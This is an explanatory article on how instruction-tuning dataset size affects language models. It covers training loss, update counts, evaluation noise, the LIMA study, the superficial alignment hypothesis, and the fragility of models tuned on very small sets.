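# Instruction-tuning dataset size: when more examples hurt and too few leave a model fragile

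## Instruction tuning and what dataset size measures

Instruction tuning trains a language model that only continues text to answer requests. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over an enormous body of text. The resulting base model may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then train it further on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Many researchers call this stage supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

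The public datasets in *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* range from 1,000 pairs to 5 million. A model's answers don't always improve as the dataset grows. Training on a thousand pairs sometimes gives good chat answers, and some scores fall when the dataset gets larger. Other things usually change along with the number of pairs, and a reader needs to know what they are to interpret either result.

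### The training loss

An example is one instruction with one response. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a fifth of their training set from how-to articles, using a title such as "How to cook an omelette?" as the instruction and the body of the article as the response. A much shorter example would pair "Which planet is the largest?" with "It is Jupiter".

During training the model reads the instruction and assigns a probability to each token of the reference response, given everything before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For an instruction p and a response of n tokens r₁ … rₙ:

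loss = −(1/n) × Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | p, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

Suppose the three words of "It is Jupiter" are one token each and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.11 and 0.92, and the loss is their average, about 0.57. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

Pretraining includes every token in this sum. Instruction tuning usually leaves out the instruction tokens, which the model reads but isn't trained to predict. How well this convention works depends partly on dataset size. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, put the instruction tokens back into the loss and found that this helped most when the training set was small or when long instructions came with short responses.

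In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) write the standard loss for a whole dataset as an average over all response tokens in all examples, so long responses weigh more than short ones.

### Examples, tokens and updates

Dataset size means the number of distinct examples unless tokens are specified. The number of examples can be a poor guide to the number of tokens because examples vary in length. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens. Its 200 how-to articles average 1,811 tokens per response and supply about half of the response tokens, while its 50 examples from an older academic collection average 92. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks and found that the datasets differed 18- to 23-fold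 in response tokens per example. The token count accounted for about 60% of the variance in the final loss. With only four datasets, though, the effect of response length is hard to separate from the effect of content.

Training proceeds in small steps. The software takes a batch of examples, computes the loss on it, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower that loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. One such change is an update, and the learning rate sets how large it is. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. It follows that

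updates = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, compared training sets of 1,000 to 90,000 examples, using three epochs and batches of 128. The smallest set therefore gave about 23 updates (1,000 × 3 ÷ 128) and the largest about 2,109. Training time also rose ninetyfold, from 15 minutes to 1,350. The learning rate in such a run typically starts near its peak and falls almost to zero by the end. Because this schedule stretches with the run, a longer run has more updates at high learning rates as well as low ones, which gives the weights far more opportunity to move away from their pretrained values.

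Other recipes give quite different numbers for similar amounts of data.

| Training run | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Updates (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues, small set | 1,000 | 3 | 128 | 23 |
| Cao and colleagues, large set | 90,000 | 3 | 128 | 2,109 |
| Zhou and colleagues, main model | 1,000 | 15 | 32 | 469 |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, smallest dataset | 1,000 | 5 | 64 | 78 |
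| Chatterjee and colleagues, largest dataset | 150,000 | 1 | 64 | 2,344 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, largest batch | 5,000 | 1 | 64 | 78 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, smallest batch | 5,000 | 1 | 8 | 625 |

Experiments that use a thousand examples can differ widely in how many updates they make. The full LIMA run makes twenty times as many as the small run of Cao and colleagues, which uses the same number of examples, though Zhou and colleagues kept a version of the LIMA model from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after about 156 to 313 updates.

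An experimenter also can't change the number of examples and hold everything else constant. At a fixed batch size, adding examples means either more updates or fewer passes over each example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a study of how to trace a model's behaviour back to its training documents, does both. It normally sets the number of epochs so that a corpus gets about 1,000 updates whatever its size. When the experimenters add distractor documents, however, they keep the number of epochs the same, so the doubled corpus takes twice as many updates. Increasing the batch size in proportion to the dataset would keep both epochs and updates constant, but batch size also affects training. O'Neill and colleagues found that smaller batches reached a lower loss over a single epoch.

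Which weights are trained also matters. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter, so a weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices of rank r and α is a constant. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the best learning rate for LoRA at about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and O'Neill and colleagues put it at about 33 times. A rate that suits one method is therefore badly wrong for the other. Thinking Machines also found that learning slows once a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity, so a curve that flattens with more data may reflect that limit rather than the data.

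### Three kinds of score

Validation loss is the same loss used in training, computed on examples held out of training. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of this loss. The model generates no text for this test. Cao and colleagues measured validation loss on responses that GPT-4 had written to 80 instructions, so a low loss meant that the fine-tuned model assigned high probability to GPT-4's wording.

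Tests of judged chat quality have the model write an answer, and a person or another language model grades it or picks the better of two. MT-Bench, a common test, has 80 conversational questions with a follow-up each, and a language model rates each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10. Judges don't always agree. In the LIMA study, two crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time (with partial credit for ties), and GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time.

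Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed test, and what it measures depends on the test:

- MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and mostly tests knowledge.
- ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.
- TruthfulQA asks about matters on which many people hold a false belief, to see whether the model repeats it.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A model can pass it with an answer that is factually wrong.

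These scores often conflict. Zhou and colleagues saw perplexity on held-out answers rise during training, normally a sign of overfitting, while the graded quality of the model's own answers improved. Their held-out answers all came from one family of question-and-answer sites, which is a narrow standard for a general assistant. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, runs with lower loss generally got better grades. This pattern did not hold when they added epochs. Loss got worse after about two epochs, but the judge's grades held steady or rose, and IFEval accuracy fell in about half of the cases. The judge was not independent, because they had refined the training responses until the responses met that same judge's criteria.

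The disagreement also appears when the data changes. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared ways of picking 500 examples for a given task. One method beat another on four of five tasks despite a much higher loss. Cao and colleagues suspect that loss and MT-Bench reflect how well a model interacts with people, whereas tests like MMLU reflect how well it answers questions. Their guess is sensible, and it means that a claim that performance fell is incomplete unless we know which score fell.

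### Comparing small sets with large ones

Researchers have compared dataset sizes in three ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The cleanest way to vary dataset size is to draw random subsets of different sizes from a single pool. Nayak and colleagues did this for sizes from 500 to 10,000, and Zhou and colleagues drew growing samples from one filtered source. The average quality of the examples then stays the same, apart from chance variation. But a larger random sample will contain more of the pool's rare kinds of request. This broader coverage is a real consequence of size, so there is no reason to correct for it.

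Another way is to rank the pool by some measure of quality and take the top 1,000, the top 20,000 and so on, so that each larger subset includes weaker examples. Cao and colleagues ran both designs on one pool of 100,000 examples. They scored examples with a formula that predicts the logarithm of the validation loss, so lower is better. In the top-ranked subsets, the average score was −0.135 at 1,000 examples, −0.072 at 20,000 and −0.024 at 90,000. In the random subsets, it stayed between −0.018 and −0.020. If a model gets worse along the top-ranked series, you can't tell from that series alone whether the added examples were too many or too poor.

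The last way is to compare different datasets that happen to differ in size. Chatterjee and colleagues used the 1,000 examples of LIMA, 52,000 from Alpaca (machine-written responses) and 150,000 from Tülu-v2 (a mixture of many sources), and trained for five, two and one epochs respectively. This suited their purpose of testing loss functions on varied data, but it would be nearly useless as evidence about size, because source, style, response length and number of epochs all change together. Yet much of the popular case for small datasets relies on comparisons like this. *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* concludes that quality beats quantity on the grounds that LIMA's data outperformed the larger and noisier Alpaca data. The comparison shows that a good small set can beat a mediocre large one, but not how well 52,000 examples of LIMA's quality would have worked.

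Only random subsets of one pool hold quality fixed.

### When a decline counts as a reversal

A reversal is a drop in a measured score when the training set grows and the recipe stays the same. Keeping the recipe the same normally means using the same base model, number of epochs, batch size and learning rate, so a larger dataset still leads to more updates. A reversal can therefore be real but caused by longer training.

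The drop in score also has to be larger than chance would produce. If dataset size made no difference, a model trained on the larger set would still score lower on any one benchmark about half the time, and on at least one of four independent benchmarks about fifteen times in sixteen.

Some of the random variation in scores comes from the test itself. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise of a model answering the same question differently on different tries. For a programming test with 164 questions and a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 164), or about 4 percentage points. Two such models, treated as independent, must differ by 11 points before the gap is significant at the usual 5% level. On MMLU, which has 14,000 questions, the required gap is a little over one point.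 Comparing the two models question by question reduces the noise considerably, because a hard question lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. Wang estimates that this pairing, combined with averaging several answers per question, lowers the detectable gap on the programming test to 2 to 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors and paired differences along with their scores.

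Error bars of this sort leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times on identical data to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they had already built five new corpora to look for such effects. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably, and much of the drop to 68.7 came from a single group of logic questions. Still, large variation between seeds is not limited to Greek. On COPA, a test of reasoning about causes, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 across five seeds, or a standard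 deviation of about 3.6 points.

Few comparisons of dataset size account for all these sources of variation. Cao and colleagues report single values without error bars. Zhou and colleagues give 95% intervals based on five sampled answers per prompt, which capture variation between answers but not between training runs. Nayak and colleagues come closest. For each size, they drew three random subsets, trained a model on each, and reported the mean with its standard error, so their error bars reflect both the choice of examples and the training run.

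Convincing evidence of a reversal would come from random subsets of one pool, with several draws and training runs at each size, the same test questions for every model, and a fall clearly larger than the standard error of the difference. The evidence would be stronger if the fall persisted over neighbouring sizes, since the lowest point on a long, noisy curve is bound to look like a dip. Such an experiment requires many training runs. If runs vary as much as the Greek ones did, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, three runs per size can detect only a fall of about seven points or more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 40 runs per condition to detect a difference of 3.2 points reliably.

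## Why about a thousand examples can be enough

The case for small datasets starts from what Zhou and colleagues, in the LIMA study, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use when it talks to people. Pretraining text includes encyclopedia entries, exam papers, forum arguments and helpful replies, and a base model can continue a question in the style of any of them. On this view, instruction tuning mostly teaches the model to choose the helpful reply.

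Zhou and colleagues inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough. The inference is reasonable because every example shows the style, whereas separate facts need separate examples. But even if a thousand examples produce a good chatbot, a larger set could still teach it something new.

### The LIMA experiment

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues looked for instructions that varied a lot and responses that sounded alike. Their 1,000 examples came from these sources:

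- 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, half of them on science and technology
- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
- 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum
- 50 lightly edited items from an academic collection of language tasks
- 200 instructions and answers that they wrote themselves in a uniform tone

The Stack Exchange answers needed a score of at least 10 and a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters. A filter removed those that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers.

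*LIMA* fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, and compared the result with five other systems on 300 prompts. Crowd workers saw two answers and either picked the better one or marked neither as significantly better. In the best-known result, they preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's or rated the two equal in 43% of cases. *MetaAI*, a critical forum post from 2023, separates the ties from the wins.

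| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Neither significantly better | Other system preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

GPT-4 won outright about three times as often as LIMA, but LIMA still did well for a model with so little fine-tuning. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 on human feedback, and Alpaca 65B was the same LLaMA model that LIMA used, fine-tuned on 52,000 noisier examples.

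LIMA also handled requests unlike its training examples. Zhou and colleagues graded its answers to 20 prompts whose format was unlike any in the training set, and 16 met the request, as did 44 of its answers to 50 randomly chosen prompts. However, they had written 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the people who wrote the training prompts had talked a good deal with those who wrote the test prompts. LIMA was also weaker in long conversations and on hostile prompts, and smaller models were less stable when trained on so few examples.

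### What the plateau can show

Zhou and colleagues then varied one property of the data at a time, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They sampled five answers to each test prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of diversity, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose instructions are all "how to" questions. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher, though they note that the sources may differ in other ways. For quality, they compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange data, and the model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher. For quantity, they drew increasingly large samples from the filtered Stack Exchange data, and the grades stayed roughly level over a sixteenfold increase.

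The plateau is evidence about the effect of dataset size, because every sample came from the same pool. Training on more Stack Exchange answers did not make this model's replies more helpful, as judged by this grader. But larger samples from one family of sites mostly add more of the same kinds of request. If the pool had also included stories, letters and summaries, adding examples might have kept improving the replies for longer.

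The grader is a bigger problem. Under its instructions, only answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists can get the top grade, and grade 5 is for an answer that is just as insightful but badly organised. Correctness isn't a criterion for any of the six grades. A model could become more accurate with more data and still get the same grade, so we can't tell from the experiment whether only style stopped improving or everything did.

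The plateau that Zhou and colleagues found doesn't hold for all data. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025), models trained on 20,000 or 30,000 examples generally did better than those trained on 10,000, and more diverse data narrowed the gap. This fits the conclusion Zhou and colleagues drew from their three experiments, that quantity helps mainly when it brings diversity.

### Random subsets on benchmarks

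*MetaAI* criticized the LIMA study for having no benchmark tests. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. They fine-tuned each model separately on LIMA's 1,000 examples, on a large "Instruct" dataset of short questions, reading exercises and similar tasks, and on a random subset of that dataset. The score below is an average over 34 benchmarks in five categories, rescaled so that 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

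| Training data | MPT-7B | MPT-30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| LIMA (1,000) | 0.341 | 0.439 |
| Random Instruct subset (5,000 for 7B, 1,000 for 30B) | 0.356 | 0.466 |
| Full Instruct (59,300 for 7B, 56,200 for 30B) | 0.360 | 0.461 |
| Instruct subset plus LIMA | 0.349 | 0.452 |

For the larger model, 1,000 random examples did as well as 56,200. Nobody had picked them for quality, so this is better evidence on size than the comparison of LIMA with Alpaca. But Jha and colleagues trained each model only once, and fine-tuning on the full dataset raised the average by only about 0.03, so any effect of size would be hard to detect.

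The category scores suggest why so few examples were enough. About three quarters of MPT-30B's gain from the full dataset came from reading comprehension, which rose from 0.484 to 0.602, while its world-knowledge score barely changed. One of the reading tests requires only the exact answer from a passage. The model probably learned to reply briefly and in the expected form, as the hypothesis predicts. LIMA's long answers teach the opposite habit, and the LIMA-trained model fell to 0.456 on reading, below the base model. MPT-7B fits this explanation less well, because its world-knowledge score rose from 0.356 to 0.381 with the subset and to 0.400 with the full dataset.

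Jha and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers to LIMA's test prompts. The 30B model trained on all 56,200 Instruct examples beat the LIMA-trained model 39.3% of the time, while the one trained on a random subset of 1,000 beat it only 20.5% of the time. For the 7B models, the figures were 45.3% and 40.9%. So 1,000 random examples were enough for the benchmarks but apparently not for chat, where LIMA's 1,000 carefully chosen examples did better than all 56,200. The comparison may exaggerate these gaps, because GPT-4 couldn't declare a tie and tends to favour longer answers with more bullet points, which the LIMA-trained models wrote.

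Combining the two kinds of data gave most of both benefits. With LIMA added to its Instruct subset, the 7B model beat the LIMA-only model 65.1% of the time and the 30B model did so 46.7% of the time, though benchmark scores fell slightly. A few thousand examples were enough as long as they covered the kinds of request in the test.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

All of this evidence leaves the hypothesis itself vague, since nobody has said what counts as a capability or how small a small dataset is. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with a length in bits. Let T be a task with a scoring rule, δ a target score and θ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task given the model is

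C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can use the model's weights and standard software libraries without adding to its length, which counts only its own code and any data or extra weights it carries. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the best score at each length. Some programs contain a prompt with a few worked examples, some contain a small training set and fine-tune the model on it when they run, and some contain a finished LoRA adapter.

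For prompts and training sets, the model is used to compress the text. A token to which the model gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits. If the tokens of "It is Jupiter" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the sentence takes 1 + 0.15 + 1.32, or about 2.5 bits. This total is the training loss, summed instead of averaged and with logarithms to base 2. Text that the model already predicts well needs almost no bits, so the compressed length measures what the program adds to the model.

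The programs were very short. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of it the Python script, raised one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Instruction following took longer programs, with the best IFEval scores coming at a little over ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is still far smaller than the roughly 24 terabytes of text used to pretrain Olmo3-7B.

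A control experiment by Vergara-Browne and colleagues shows the role of pretraining. The best program for the pretrained Olmo3-7B reached 67.6% on GSM8K, but no program got a network of the same design with random weights past 1.1%.

These lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. They also can't be read as dataset sizes, because the measure doesn't count the work of finding the program. The adapters were trained on full datasets, which for maths meant 395,000 problems. A short program shows that the model needed little added information, but it may take a great many examples to find that information. Only the programs that contain their own training set directly relate length in bits to number of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried sets of 8 to 32,768 examples, and these programs gave the best scores at medium lengths, while prompts did best at the shortest lengths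 and adapters at the longest.

### How deep the change goes

The success of short prompts agrees with a finding in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025). Base models that received a few examples and some hints about content, but no fine-tuning, gave answers that resembled those of fine-tuned assistants as closely as the assistants' answers resembled one another.

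A change that takes few bits to describe can still affect layers well before the last one. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when only its last layer changes. Changing that layer made the model safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the fully trained model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to the last layer, and they found other programs that were both shorter and more accurate. Their objection seems right if the question is how much a model has to learn. The last-layer result still rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which fine-tuning only adjusts the final choice of words.

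In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions, then compared the probes' results with the models' own answers. In every model, probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement containing a negation was true, yet several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers. This is close to the hypothesis that the knowledge is already present and later training connects it to the output.

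Fine-tuning can also connect what a model represents to the wrong answers. When models judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, post-training on average made their answers worse, although probes still separated the texts well. In the two models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning and lay in the weights of early layers. When he added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a fine-tuning set, the model improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages were inverted. A couple of thousand examples can thus change how a model judges texts without much effect on what it represents, and the change may not suit every kind of text.

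### Accuracy that keeps rising

The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on sets that grew from 100 examples to as many as 10,000 or so, and tested them on tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

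P = a × D^(1/b)

The larger b is, the less each additional example adds. Multiplying the dataset by ten multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/b), which gives these gains for Llama-3-8B:

| Task | b | Relative gain from doubling the data | Relative gain from ten times the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 9.5% | 35% |
| Questions that take several steps | 7.77 | 9.3% | 34% |
| Instruction following, Conifer data | 11.90 | 6.0% | 21% |
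| Instruction following, Dolly data | 21.12 | 3.3% | 12% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 3.0% | 10% |

On maths, the fitted curve rises from about 36% at 100 examples to 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. The two instruction-following rows use the same test, IFEval. Conifer's instructions contain constraints like those in the test, while Dolly's mostly don't, so how much adding examples helps depends heavily on what they contain.

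The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise. Each fit uses only a handful of dataset sizes, and a power law cannot hold indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Raghavendra and colleagues also used larger batches for larger datasets, but they trained for three epochs at every size, so the number of updates still rose from 150 with 100 examples to 375 with 1,000 and about 1,400 with 7,500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training.

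They also used GPT-4o to check each wrong response for format and reasoning errors. The training answers followed a fixed format, with smaller questions leading to a final answer. Format errors had nearly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset.

Judges can reward style over accuracy, which helps to explain LIMA's good results with human and AI judges. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K maths problems. On the GSM8K test, the first got 14.7% right and the second got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model 0.24% of the time. It was rewarding the LIMA-trained model's chatty style, even though that model was usually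 wrong. Judges aren't always this unreliable, since GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on the questions that take several steps.

In a last experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended. When the prompt included the relevant event, the base model correctly answered 34% of the harder questions, which required one further step of reasoning. A model previously fine-tuned on multi-step questions correctly answered 71%. That fine-tuning had supplied no news, so it must have improved the model's use of facts in the prompt.

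### How both findings can hold

Much of the disagreement is about what "enough" means. Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that a small number of examples will bring a model to its best score, and they show that this is false for maths. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the claim has to specify a target score. A model may need very few examples to become good at a task but many more to reach its best score.

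Their own results have this shape. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits. Gaining six more points, to 78.4%, took a program roughly 275 times as long, about 1.2 million bits, and even longer programs added little. Gains under the power law are also steepest at the start. Neither set of results shows a point where a thousand examples suddenly become enough.

The base model also matters. Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curves put Llama-2-7B at about 15% after 1,000 GSM8K examples, Llama-3-8B at 47% and Llama-3-70B at 69%. The examples are the same, so the differences must come from the models. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws mostly on abilities acquired in pretraining. A dataset large enough for one model can therefore be far too small for another.

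Raghavendra and colleagues say that fine-tuning may improve a model's reasoning or only teach the model to apply its reasoning effectively. The second explanation is much more likely for the first large gain, because a 545-byte program is too small to teach arithmetic. Neither study's results can show which explanation is right for the slower gains that follow. The hypothesis therefore best supports using small datasets for chat style and answer format, and its support is weakest for tasks where the score depends on getting a long chain of steps right.

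## What very small training sets leave fragile

A model fine-tuned on a thousand examples can answer well most of the time and still fail in ways a user would soon notice. It may lose track of a conversation, help with a harmful request, or do worse when a user rewords an instruction. Training it again with a different random seed may produce a noticeably different model. Models trained on far more data have some of the same weaknesses, so the small training set is probably not the only cause.

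### How an average hides failures

Suppose one model scores 7 out of 10 on each of 100 prompts, and another scores 7.5 on 90 of them and 2.5 on the other 10. Both average 7. In *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish such models with a worst-case score, which covers only the lowest tenth of results. It would be 7 for the first model and 2.5 for the second.

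They calculated it in two ways. First, they scored every answer with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, and averaged the lowest 10% of the scores. Second, they had Claude 2 compare each answer with one from a model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and looked separately at the 10% of prompts with the lowest reward scores. The lowest 10% can contain different prompts for different models.

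One of their comparisons shows that similar averages can hide a large difference on hard prompts. They trained two models on 10,000 examples each, chosen by different methods from UltraChat, a pool of 1.3 million chats. Against the Alpaca model over all prompts, wins exceeded losses by 22.4% of comparisons for one model and 22.6% for the other. On the hardest tenth of prompts, the leads were 17.5% and 28.0%. A tenth of the prompts is a small sample, so a single gap like this could partly be luck.

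### Different results from the same recipe

Zhou and colleagues used at least 2,000 examples in the experiments on their 7-billion-parameter model. They explain in a footnote that 1,000 could work but that at least 2,000 made the results more stable. They give no figures and don't define stability. At 15 epochs and batches of 64, doubling the data also raised the number of updates from about 234 to 469, so longer training may account for some of the added stability.

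A single trained model can also answer the same question well once and poorly the next time, because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. LIMA generally answered well, but Zhou and colleagues warn that an unlucky choice of tokens or a hostile prompt often led to a weak response.

In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 100, 200, 300, 600 or 900 examples of a narrow task: identifying themes in interviews with parents of children who have a rare heart condition. A judge model compared the themes with a baseline. The fine-tuned model's win rate rose most between 100 and 300 examples, and Yi and colleagues conclude that examples beyond about 300 mainly reduce variation between runs.

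The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The error bars on their curve are 95% confidence intervals for a win rate over 100 comparisons per condition. The width of these intervals depends only on the win rate and the number of comparisons, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. With 70 wins out of 100, the interval runs from about 60% to 78%. The examples were also less varied than their number suggests, because all of them paraphrased the same ten themes. The curve may have flattened at 300 because more paraphrases taught the model nothing new.

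They also measured repeatability more directly, by running each system five times and calculating how many words and word pairs the resulting themes shared. Ordinary GPT-4o scored 0.407, and the fine-tuned model on its own scored 0.104. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples made the output much less repeatable, at least in its wording. Some of this variation may be harmless, since a model trained on many rewordings of each theme might well learn to reword.

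Evidence from other tasks gives only modest support to the idea that larger training sets produce steadier results. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* compares classification tasks with training sets of different sizes. Tasks with more data tended to have less variance between seeds, but the correlation was only −0.25, so size accounts for about 6% of the differences in variance. Two tasks with fairly large training sets, MultiRC and WiC, still had high variance. Size correlated more strongly, at 0.41, with consistency, which is how often models trained with different seeds agree. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in how many of their labels are wrong, so neither correlation isolates the effect of size.

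In the Greek experiment, one of three otherwise identical runs scored about eight points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all three models always reasoned in Greek and at similar length, averaging 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. The runs had learned language and length equally well, yet they differed in accuracy and in following a simple format. Someone who read a few answers from each model might not have noticed these differences.

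### Requests that no example covers

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples is a single prompt and response. Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with the model and graded each reply. The model failed on 15 of 42 turns, and in six of the ten conversations it failed within three exchanges. In one, the model wrote that it would use a time machine to watch the Apollo 11 landing. When the user asked for a fictional essay about this, it mostly repeated its earlier answer.

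Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations, ten they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and trained the model again from the start. In ten new conversations based on the same prompts, the retrained model failed on 1 of 46 turns. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They preferred the new model in seven of the conversations and called the other three ties.

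The 30 added dialogues enlarged the training set by only 3%, so the number of examples is very unlikely to explain the change. The model had lacked examples of conversation. The improvement also fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since 30 dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch.

An appendix to *LIMA* describes an even smaller fix for a model that often ignored requests for a particular structure. When asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named parts, the model invented a company and listed what a plan would include. Zhou and colleagues added six training examples with constraints on structure, such as a product page with three specified headings. The retrained model wrote the marketing plan under the requested headings, though none of the six examples was a marketing plan. They tested only a few such prompts and show two, which is too few to establish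 a success rate.

Gaps like these are easy to fill once someone has found them. But the people who build a small set have to think of every important kind of request in advance, or discover the omissions by testing.

Bukharin and colleagues tried to choose examples for coverage automatically. Their method, QDIT, starts with a large pool V and measures how well a selected set A represents it:

d(A) = Σ (over every v in V) of the largest sim(a, v) for any a in A

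Here sim is the similarity between two instructions, computed from numerical representations of their text. For each instruction in the pool, the formula takes the closest match in the selected set, and it adds up these similarities. The total is high when few instructions in the pool are far from a selected one. QDIT then builds the set one example at a time, always adding the example with the highest value of

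(1 − α) × (increase in d) + α × (quality of the example)

Bukharin and colleagues compared random selection, selection on quality alone (α = 1), and QDIT with α at 0.7 or 0.9. Within each pool, every model was trained on the same number of examples for the same number of updates. The table gives each model's lead over the Alpaca model (wins minus losses, as a percentage of comparisons). In each cell, the first number covers all prompts and the second covers the hardest tenth.

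| Pool (examples selected) | Random | Quality only | Quality and diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (3,000) | −7.1 / −6.9 | −8.0 / −12.7 | +2.6 / −7.6 |
| Dolly (1,000) | −36.0 / −36.8 | −29.0 / −31.9 | −26.1 / −25.8 |
| Mixed sources (10,000) | −10.1 / −6.0 | −4.1 / −1.1 | −1.3 / −2.7 |
| LMSYS-Chat (10,000) | +11.3 / +5.7 | +19.8 / +5.2 | +22.4 / +14.9 |
| UltraChat (10,000) | +13.8 / +7.4 | +22.4 / +17.5 | +22.6 / +28.0 |

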